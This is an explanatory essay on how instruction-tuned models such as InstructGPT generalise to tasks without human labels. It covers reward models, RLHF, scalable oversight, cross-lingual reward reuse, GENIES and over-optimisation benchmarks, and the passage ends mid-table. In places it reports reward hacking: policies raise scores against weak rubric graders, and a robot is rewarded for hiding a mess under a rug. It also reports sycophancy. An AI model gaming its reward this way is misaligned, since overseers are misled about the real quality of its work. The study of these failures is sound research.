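# Instruction following on tasks nobody supervised, and how much human supervision is needed

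## How models are trained to follow instructions, and where the human labels stop

A language model follows instructions when it does what a request asks, within the limits the request sets, instead of merely continuing the text. To teach this, developers have people write good responses to sample requests or pick the best of several responses, then train the model to match. People can do this for only a limited set of tasks, and users ask for many others that had no human examples or judgements in training. Models often follow those instructions too, and the more widely they do this, the less human supervision a capable model needs.

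In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made by training its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. They saw "some evidence" that InstructGPT also follows instructions in settings "that we don't supervise it in", such as non-English and code-related tasks. They considered this generalisation important because having people supervise a model on every task it performs would be "prohibitively expensive", and they called for more research on how well this generalisation works as models become more capable.

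The paper words the claim more carefully elsewhere. Its introduction refers to tasks with "very little direct supervision signal", rather than none. Its results section suggests only that alignment methods (ways of making a model act as people intend) could "in some cases" produce the desired behaviour on inputs that people had not directly supervised. The paper does not measure how often the model followed instructions in other languages or about code; it shows a few examples, on hand-picked prompts. The 2022 claim was therefore a hopeful observation, and how much it shows depends on which training steps used human labels.

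### Pretraining and demonstrations

GPT-3 had already gone through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the internet. Pretraining needs no human labels because the text itself contains the right answers. It gives a model broad knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it continued with another question, "What can you learn from socks?", and then a mock-mystical answer, as an odd web page might.

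The next stage was supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors, the labellers, wrote demonstrations of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The training set held 12,725 prompts (the text that a user submits). OpenAI's customers had written only 1,430, and labellers wrote the other 11,295 because early in the project customers seldom phrased their prompts as instructions. The total somewhat overstates the variety, because labellers wrote general instructions with several worked examples each, and the researchers built more than one prompt from the same instruction by sampling different examples.

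### The reward model

In the next stage, the labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 training prompts, and a separate model learned to predict their preferences. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Ouyang and colleagues built it from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

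A ranking of K responses breaks down into K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Training then looks for the parameters that make this loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters and x for a prompt. Of the two responses in a pair, y_w is the one the labeller preferred and y_l the other. D is the dataset of human comparisons, and E means an average over it. The reward model gives response y to prompt x the score r_θ(x, y). The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs from each ranking.

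Suppose the reward model scores two responses at 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. (The labellers happened to agree with one another at about the same rate, 72.6%.) The pair adds about 0.31 to the loss if the labeller preferred the higher-scoring response, and about 1.31 if the labeller preferred the other one. In the second case, training pulls the two scores towards each other. Scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same result because only the difference counts, so the researchers shifted the whole scale to make the labellers' demonstrations average zero.

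### Reinforcement learning without labels

In the last stage, the reward model replaces the labellers. The policy, the model that writes the responses, starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes one response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The 31,144 training prompts all came from customers, and none had a human label. Training ran for 256,000 rounds, or about eight responses per prompt. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the human feedback reaches the policy only through the reward model.

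The policy's training maximises this quantity:

$$J(\phi) = E_{x,y}\big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\,\Delta(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,E_{z}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

$$\Delta(x,y) = \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)$$

The policy has parameters φ and gives response y to prompt x with probability π_φ(y | x). The supervised fine-tuned model gives it with probability π_0(y | x), and Δ is log π_φ(y | x) − log π_0(y | x). The first average is over prompts from the reinforcement-learning set and the policy's responses to them. In that average, r_θ is the reward model's score, and the β term is a penalty that grows as the policy makes a response likelier than the fine-tuned model did. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting toward responses that score well without being good.

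The penalty is mild when β is 0.02, the value in the paper. One extra point of reward offsets the penalty from a Δ of 50. If that Δ is spread evenly over a response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each token becomes about 1.65 times as likely as before.

The γ term rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well and has nothing to do with instructions. The letter z stands for a passage of that text, and Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8. Without this term, the policy's scores fell on several standard language tests.

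| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Written by customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### Two models that have to generalise

The reward model has to score responses that nobody ranked. Its loss is averaged only over D, so training does not directly fit its scores for prompts unlike those in D. Those scores may still be sensible if the model has learned something general about good responses. The responses are also new, because most of the ones labellers ranked came from supervised models, while the policy shifts during training towards whatever scores highest.

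Ouyang and colleagues tested how well the reward model generalises to new labellers. Reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted the preferences of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. This suggests that the quirks of individual labellers do not matter much, but it is not evidence either way about new kinds of task.

The policy also has to generalise, since users will send it requests unlike any in its training data. Suppose the developers have no prompts in Welsh. The policy then gets no training signal on Welsh and has to apply what it learned from English. The developers could add Welsh prompts to the reinforcement-learning set without paying for labels, because that stage needs none. But the reward model would then have to score Welsh responses even though no labeller ever ranked one. Much of the argument about cost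 depends on whether it can, because if so, developers can use unlabelled prompts as training data.

There is some reason to expect instruction following to carry over to tasks without human labels. In its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts alone. The training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which left little room to teach new abilities. On this hypothesis, GPT-3 already knew French and Python, and the labels only had to teach it to use them on request. Even if the hypothesis is right, labels on other tasks will not help much where the pretrained model lacks the ability altogether.

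### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

A task can lack supervision in three quite different ways, and it is easy to slide from one to another. (All three differ from "unsupervised learning", the textbook term for training on data without labels.)

The mildest case is a new prompt of a kind already labelled, such as a request for a story about a heron when labellers have ranked stories about frogs. Open-ended generation accounted for 45.6% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data and brainstorming for another 11.2%, so a new request for a story or a list of ideas resembles many labelled examples. Most of the 31,144 unlabelled prompts are presumably of this sort. A pipeline must handle them to be useful, and few people would find it remarkable that InstructGPT's did.

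The 2022 claim concerns a harder case, kinds of task that are absent from the labels or very rare in them. Languages other than English were rare. An automatic language detector classed about 96% of some 110,000 data points as English, but it made mistakes, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or higher. All other languages together would then account for about 4,400 data points at 96%, or about 1,100 at 99%. Ouyang and colleagues list three dozen of these languages, from Spanish to Tibetan. The total seems to include validation data and the unlabelled reinforcement-learning prompts, so people must have labelled even fewer foreign-language prompts for training. Labellers had general instructions to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in a language they did not speak. Code also made up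 a tiny share of the data.

So "settings that we don't supervise it in" is a little too strong, and the weaker wording about very little direct supervision fits the data better. The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop labelling a kind of task entirely, because a few hundred examples may help considerably, though they may not be enough. InstructGPT accepted the premise of the sock question and offered several theories of why eating one might help. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was that few training prompts had contained a false premise.

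People cannot judge some tasks reliably, however many labellers a developer hires. The clearest example is a proof or a large program beyond the skill of every available reviewer. A summary of a long book comes close, because checking it properly means reading the book. A request in Albanian is not such a task, because a developer can hire a labeller who reads Albanian. The InstructGPT results have almost no bearing on tasks that people cannot judge, because labellers were told to skip them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly face the problems that arise only with systems of superhuman ability.

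### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on more work, or harder work, than they could check unaided. It addresses both the expense of labels and the limits of human judgement. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Paul Christiano and John Schulman, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on InstructGPT. The paper focuses on expense and gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want a result that the user would still be happy with after hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend hours on every training example, so they rely on quick signals such as visible dirt on the floor. A robot trained only on visible dirt would be rewarded for hiding a mess under the rug.

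Much of the discussion of scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concerns an agent that sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions but is judged on its performance on all of them. One proposal is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions where the true reward is missing. InstructGPT's reward model does much the same for text. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also warns that this approach risks harmful behaviour caused by bad extrapolation from limited samples.

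Later definitions of scalable oversight emphasise the ability of the supervised system relative to its supervisor. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that might outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, which leaves humans out of the definition. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) keeps both original concerns, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour.

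The choice of definition affects whether scalable oversight counts as current practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both the 2016 and 2022 definitions and reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Yet a reward model that extends a limited supply of human labels seems to meet the 2016 definition, and OpenAI's default models in 2022 had been trained with one. The paper's finding makes sense for the more ambitious protocols, which are meant for systems that outperform their overseers.

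### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Newer pipelines keep the same broad stages, but the reward in the last stage comes from more sources. When a program can check the answer, developers often reward correct answers directly instead of using a preference-based reward model. *K2-Think* (2025), for instance, describes a reasoning system trained on nearly 92,000 automatically checkable prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. People don't need to compare responses for such tasks, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that most real-world tasks have no checkable answer.

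For those tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, written lists of what a good response should contain, with a language model as the grader. People then write criteria instead of comparing responses. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had written about seven yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts, and one of Google's Gemini models graded the responses against them. Some pipelines also use a model to write the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a prompt for generating a rubric from a question and a reference answer, with each criterion marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses models to train the grader, which learns from the median of scores from several frontier models.

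Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this goes into commercial models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but adds that developers often document the practice only in part. Preference labels are also still used. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data" from reinforcement learning among the training text, a phrase that could cover preferences from people or from AI systems.

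An AI grader with a rubric still has to score responses that no person has looked at, just as InstructGPT's reward model did. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards extend reinforcement learning beyond domains where answers can be checked, but make it depend heavily on the grader's quality. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained against weak graders kept raising their training reward after their scores from an independent panel of AI graders had levelled off.

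## How well a reward model judges tasks nobody labelled

When a developer adds unlabelled prompts to reinforcement learning, the policy gets no signal about them except the reward model's scores, so it learns to write whatever scores highly. If the reward model scores fluent but wrong Welsh above correct Welsh, it will push the policy towards the wrong Welsh. Scoring every Welsh response two points too high does no harm, because training only favours the better-scoring responses to each prompt. The reward model therefore has to rank the responses to an unfamiliar prompt correctly, but its scores need not be comparable between prompts.

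InstructGPT offers little evidence about how well a reward model judges tasks nobody labelled. In Ouyang and colleagues' cross-validation, reward models predicted the preferences of held-out labellers almost as well as those of labellers in the training set. Their accuracy in both cases was close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, so there was little room to do better. But the kinds of task were the same in training and testing. A test of the 2022 claim would have to hold out a kind of task, for example by training a reward model on everything except summaries and then measuring its accuracy on summaries.

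### Reusing a reward model in another language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human judgements in only one language, then used it to improve a policy in another. They tested this on summarisation in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and on open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. The underlying models were pretrained on multiple languages.

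They used the reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO, as was done for InstructGPT, and for best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt (here 64), and the user gets the one with the highest score. PPO improved dialogue only slightly, so people judged only best-of-n responses for that task.

Speakers of English and Spanish compared the optimised responses with those of the supervised fine-tuned model in the same language. A win rate of 50% would mean that the reward model had not helped. For summaries, the win rates were:

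| Language of the reward model | English, best-of-n | English, PPO | Spanish, best-of-n | Spanish, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| English | 60.9% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 62.6% | 58.7% | 69.0% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 51.9% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 61.8% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 52.3% | 66.2% | 61.2% | 64.7% |

In dialogue, the Spanish reward model scored 71.4% on English responses, higher than the English reward model's 67.6%. The English model scored 52.0% on Spanish responses, lower than the Spanish model's 56.4%.

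Across both tasks, people judged 22 combinations in which the reward model was trained on another language. The win rate was above 50% in all 22, and the foreign reward model beat the native one in 12. The second result is much less certain, because most of the gaps between foreign and native reward models are smaller than the margin of error, which is roughly 10 percentage points for best-of-n (100 pairs of responses per combination) and 6 for PPO (250 pairs).

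The pattern was clearer in comparisons by AI judges, which covered many more responses. According to both GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-L, the English reward model picked better summaries than the native one in all five other languages. In Russian, for example, PaLM-2-L's judgments gave the English model a win rate of 70.7% and the native one 63.6%. The AI judgments matched human ones 59% to 69% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another on such tasks.

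### Why would a foreign reward model do better?

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model is harder to exploit when it was trained in a different language from the policy. A Spanish reward model may favour certain Spanish words because they happened to appear in good training examples, and a Spanish policy can learn to use those words. A Turkish reward model has no such bias toward Spanish words.

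The evidence for this is thin. A simple count of words explained 65% of the variation in the reward model's scores when it worked in its own language and 63% when it worked in another. A new reward model trained on judgements translated into the target language had an average win rate of 57.5%, against 58.8% for the untranslated foreign reward model, but translation errors could account for so small a gap. The paper also reports no clear link between how far a policy had moved from its starting point and how good it was, and so no evidence of over-optimisation. If native reward models lose because policies exploit them, some sign of it should have appeared there.

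The English reward model for summaries may simply have done well because it had more training data. It was trained on 14,031 examples, while each of the others had between 7,679 and 8,741. The amount of data cannot fully explain the results, though, because with PPO the best reward model for English summaries was the Vietnamese one, trained on 7,844 examples.

They also could not predict which languages would work well together. The amount of pretraining text did not explain the results. They tested 123 grammatical and phonological features, and four seemed to matter before they corrected for the number of tests, fewer than the six or so expected by chance.

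The reward models' accuracy did not explain much either. The Spanish one chose the human-preferred English reply 65.4% of the time, slightly less often than a rule based only on length (66.1%), yet it produced the 71.4% win rate. A reward model can apparently be mediocre at predicting individual human choices and still be useful for picking one response out of 64. Some of that usefulness may come from crude cues such as length. The dialogue reward models agreed with the length rule on 72.6% of examples, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracy alone.

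These results support the cost argument, within limits. The policies already had demonstrations in the target language, and results often got much worse when Wu and colleagues replaced those with machine translations. All six languages are fairly well resourced. The most important limit is that the task stayed the same. A summary that leaves out the main point is bad in any language, so what a reward model has learned about good summaries also applies in Turkish.

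### Instruction following or something that resembles it

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, changed the task between training and testing. They built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model on the first dataset in each pair and tested it on the second. Every test item had an instruction, a response that clearly followed it and one that did not, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their main reward model was based on LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta with about 30 billion parameters.

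In many of the pairs, the training and test tasks were simply very different, and the results were encouraging. A reward model trained only on Python programming reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history (the appendix gives 90%). Training on easy visual puzzles carried over to much harder ones. Taken alone, these results suggest that the reward model had learned what it means to follow an instruction.

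Clymer and colleagues then built tests in which following the instruction came apart from writing a normal, sensible response. Some asked for a wrong answer. Others used trick questions that people tend to get wrong, or mentioned a reward of $100 for disobeying. To check that the base model could handle these tests at all, they also trained reward models directly on the test material:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on the test material |
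|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Python programming | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% |
| Mathematics | Instructions with a bribe to disobey | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Visual puzzles | Trick questions with an intuitive wrong answer | 13.2% | 100% |

Training on Python produced good judgements about US history but worse-than-chance judgements about requests for wrong answers. The base model could tell the responses apart, but the training had not taught it to judge them by the instruction. Training on visual puzzles, however, gave 94.4% accuracy on one such test, which measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

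To test what the reward models had learned, Clymer and colleagues compared them with a rule that involves no training, which is to choose the response to which the pretrained model assigns a higher probability (lower perplexity). Across the test items, the reward models agreed with this rule 70% of the time and were right 66% of the time, so they predicted which response was more probable slightly better than which one followed the instruction. On ordinary tasks, the more probable response is usually also the better one.

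The reward models may not have been using probability as a cue. If they were, they should have relied on it most when it worked best in training, but the correlation between the two was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training picks out whatever features are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone, though they consider their evidence for this weak too. Larger models did better on the ordinary tests but not, on average, on the trick tests, though the largest model was only about ten times the size of the smallest.

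A few labels sometimes made a large difference. In most of the pairs of training and test data that Clymer and colleagues tried this on, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test data completely changed the result. But when every good response in training had been the shorter one, the reward model kept favouring short responses even after 10% of the examples contradicted that pattern. Still, the few foreign-language and code examples in InstructGPT's data could have mattered more than their number suggests.

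The trick tests deliberately use rare cases, such as a user offering a chatbot $100 to disobey, so a reward model that fails them may still do well on nearly everything people ask. These failures matter somewhat less if the reward model is used only to measure quality. They matter much more when a policy trains against the reward model because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, it then has to hold up in the worst case and not just on average.

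### Over-optimisation

A policy optimised for high scores will tend to produce responses that the reward model overrates. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls.

Suppose the score is true quality X plus an independent random error Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. If a response gets the score s, its expected quality is

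$$E[X \mid \text{score}=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the reward model's error on a familiar task has a variance of 0.25. The best-scoring of 100 responses then has an average score of about 2.8 and an average quality of 2.2. On an unfamiliar task with an error variance of 4, the average score rises to 5.6 and the average quality drops to 1.1. Choosing from more responses makes the score overstate quality by more. On the unfamiliar task, the overstatement averages 1.0 with two responses and 4.5 with 100.

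Even so, quality never falls in this example. It falls when the reward model badly overrates a rare kind of response. Suppose that one response in 100 has a flaw, such as an invented quotation, that the reward model mistakes for excellence and scores above everything else. Its true quality is −3. The reward model scores all other responses perfectly, and their quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Best-of-n sampling then gives:

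| Responses written (n) | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Average quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.87 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.98 |

A reward model that is wrong about 1% of responses would score very well on an accuracy test. It is useful for choosing among 16 responses, but choosing among 100 with it is worse than using no reward model.

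Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they let InstructGPT's reward model play the part of the human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised policies against those, and checked the results with the original. For best-of-n sampling, true quality followed the formula

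$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here d measures how far best-of-n sampling has moved from the original policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The formula was chosen after data up to n = 1,000 had been seen, and was tested successfully up to n = 60,000.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. That figure applies to a reward model trained on no other comparisons, so a new task doesn't necessarily need 2,000 of its own. InstructGPT used a penalty for drifting away from the starting model to limit over-optimisation. In these experiments, the penalty did no more than stopping the training earlier would, although Gao and colleagues warn that this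 may depend on their settings.

They drew their prompts from the InstructGPT distribution, so over-optimisation does not need an unfamiliar task. An unfamiliar task should bring it on sooner if the reward model makes more or larger errors there. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give this a mathematical form. In their model, the improvement in true quality can be at most

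$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread in the quality of responses, K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, and M is the number of human comparisons. The letter p stands for the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. It serves as a rough measure of how well labels on one prompt carry over to others.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second term is 8.7, and the improvement can reach 4.2σ. If p falls to 0.0001, the term is 4.1 and the limit drops to 2.9σ. A developer should then stop optimising much earlier, because moving the policy past that point adds only the risk of over-optimisation. Since p and M appear only as a product, a developer needs a hundred times as many labels to reach the same limit if they carry over a hundredth as well.

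In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, the results closely matched the predicted dependence on the number of comparisons. The role of p rests on the theory, and Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure that is not central to their analysis. Estimating a real developer's budget from p would not be safe.

### Newer reward models and AI graders

The reward models in the language study and in GENIES are now several generations old. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 newer ones, including general-purpose language models used as graders. Most of the 1,865 prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. On most prompts, the reward model had to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench,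 the most widely used test of this kind.

The weakest area was precise instruction following. Each prompt contained a condition, such as answering without the letter "u", that only one of the four responses met. The 21 top models listed scored between 35.0% and 66.3% on this task, compared with between 80.5% and 98.4% on picking out the response that stayed on topic. This resembles the GENIES result in that the reward models were much better at recognising a generally good answer than at checking whether it followed the instruction.

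AI graders also had trouble with precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9% on them and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may well do better. The result still matters for rubrics, because the grader has to decide whether a response meets each condition. Spelling out the conditions may make that easier, but the rubric experiments with weak graders showed that it does not remove over-optimisation. None of the six areas in RewardBench 2 is devoted to languages other than English, for which Malik and colleagues point to a separate benchmark, M-RewardBench.

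A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between scores on its benchmark and results with best-of-16 sampling, but the link with training results is weaker. In the paper's tests of policies trained with 17 reward models, those with middling and high scores mostly produced equally good policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

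The exceptions are directly relevant to unlabelled tasks. Results dropped significantly when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the prompts used for reinforcement learning. They dropped even more when the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model.

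## Following instructions on new kinds of task

The 2022 claim was about the policy, which has to generate a good response, whereas a reward model only has to identify one. Ouyang and colleagues illustrated the claim with two examples, a story in French and a question about code.

### The French story and the code question

One prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 generated three more writing prompts, including one about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT wrote a story in French about a lost and exhausted frog that jumps into a time machine.

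The other prompt contained a short Python function and a question about the purpose of a list called C. The function calculates binomial coefficients, the number of ways to choose r things from n. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice answers and picked none of them. InstructGPT answered that the list stores the value of the binomial coefficient as the function runs. Ouyang and colleagues call this answer not quite correct. The list holds a series of coefficients, which the function updates until the last entry is the one being calculated.

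Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but did not pick the best outputs or count successes. They write that InstructGPT answered questions about code reliably, but often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do both kinds of task with more careful prompting, and answered this code question about half the time even without it. For code, the training seems mainly to have made an existing ability more reliable.

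Neither example is an entirely new kind of task. Labellers had seen many requests for stories, and one of the paper's sample instructions is a request for a story about a wise frog. The French prompt differs only in language, and later studies measured transfer across languages properly. The code question is further from the labelled data, but question answering was common there too.

### Where it went wrong

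The paper gives the sock question as a counter-example, in which InstructGPT accepted a false premise. Ouyang and colleagues write that their models do not generalise well to such instructions.

In another example, InstructGPT generalised too widely from its training. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that the reward model learned to reward hedging in general.

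InstructGPT also did worse on instructions with several explicit conditions, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The proposed remedy for the false premises and the hedging was adversarial data collection, in which labellers find and label prompts that the model handles badly. This might well work, but it requires more supervision.

### Tests on held-out tasks

Other researchers were already measuring transfer between tasks. They took public datasets for tasks such as classification or question answering, added a written instruction to each, fine-tuned a model on some of them and tested it on the rest. Ouyang and colleagues summarise this work as consistently finding that such training improves performance on the held-out tasks, with or without worked examples in the prompt. The results are weaker evidence about new kinds of task when the training set includes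 datasets similar to the held-out ones, for example when a model is trained on one collection of film reviews and tested on another.

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with this approach. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0, both from 2021. On prompts written by OpenAI's customers, these models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. They did worse than the model fine-tuned only on the labellers' demonstrations, which was trained on just 12,725 prompts. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

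Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Public datasets consist mostly of tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering, but these tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Most of the rest was open-ended writing and brainstorming. It is also hard to make public datasets as varied as what real users type.

The comparison favoured InstructGPT, because the test prompts came from the same kind of customer as its training data and the labellers had helped to train it. Ouyang and colleagues accept that users also need the tasks in public datasets and that the broadest model would be trained on both kinds of data. Even so, training on nearly 80 times as many examples did not make up for training on the wrong kinds of task.

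### Imitation or reinforcement learning

InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage needed no labels, so it would be convenient if that stage also generalized to new inputs better than imitating demonstrations does.

Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that models trained with RLHF handled inputs unlike their training data better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. The RLHF models' outputs were also less varied, and Kirk and colleagues called for more research on this tradeoff.

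Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, studied how models handle new combinations of familiar parts. In one of their datasets, a model learns to turn commands into actions from examples such as "run and turn left" and "jump twice after run", and is then tested on "jump twice and turn left". They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on correct answers, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded exactly correct outputs. Across eight tests, this raised accuracy by 0.3 to 6.6 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning. When the supervised models got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a structure that was common in training.

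The gains were modest, and the models remained poor at commands longer than those in training. One model's score on these longer commands rose from 11.9% to 18.5%, or to 23.4% with a reward that gave partial credit.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations, may also generalise better than its reputation suggests. The 2025 paper *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* attributes much of the apparent memorisation to training data that repeats the same prompt wording in every example. A model can then learn to respond to the familiar wording without using its content. When the prompts varied and the demonstrations included step-by-step reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tests.

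*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument. In its mathematical model, a problem has K possible solution methods. If every method that a shifted test requires made up at least 1/log K of the training data, supervised fine-tuning still works on that test, and its error rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/K³. Reinforcement learning explores the methods, so it spreads its probability more evenly over them.

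Taken literally, the condition is strict. With K = 100 and natural logarithms, the required share is about 22%, so the training data can cover at most four of the 100 methods well enough. The theorem suggests why a few dominant patterns in the demonstrations could leave a model unprepared for anything else. However, it does not show that imitation fails on the remaining methods, and real tasks do not come with a clearly defined list of methods.

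### Constraints of an unseen type

Constraints on the output, such as a word limit or a forbidden letter, are useful for testing instruction following because a program can check whether the output meets them. IFEval, the most popular benchmark of this kind, has 25 types of constraint. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The underlying requests came from real users and had not appeared in public data. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. (These scores are too old to judge the strongest models of 2026 by.)

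Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints. The gap between the two benchmarks doesn't quite prove this, because they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, and some of the gap could be due to that difficulty. They ran a smaller, cleaner experiment in which they trained a model on constraints from IFEval and changed only the numbers for the test. For example, the maximum number of sentences ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. The model did consistently worse than one trained on the same range as the test, so it had partly learned the particular numbers it was trained on.

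They then tried to fix the problem with reinforcement learning, using 29 further types of constraint as well as IFEval's 25. None of the training types appear in IFBench. A program checked each response, so people had to write the constraints and the checking code but did not have to judge any responses. For a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Training | IFEval (familiar constraints) | IFBench (new constraints) | AlpacaEval 2 (general response quality) |
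|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for meeting constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, plus a reward model for general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

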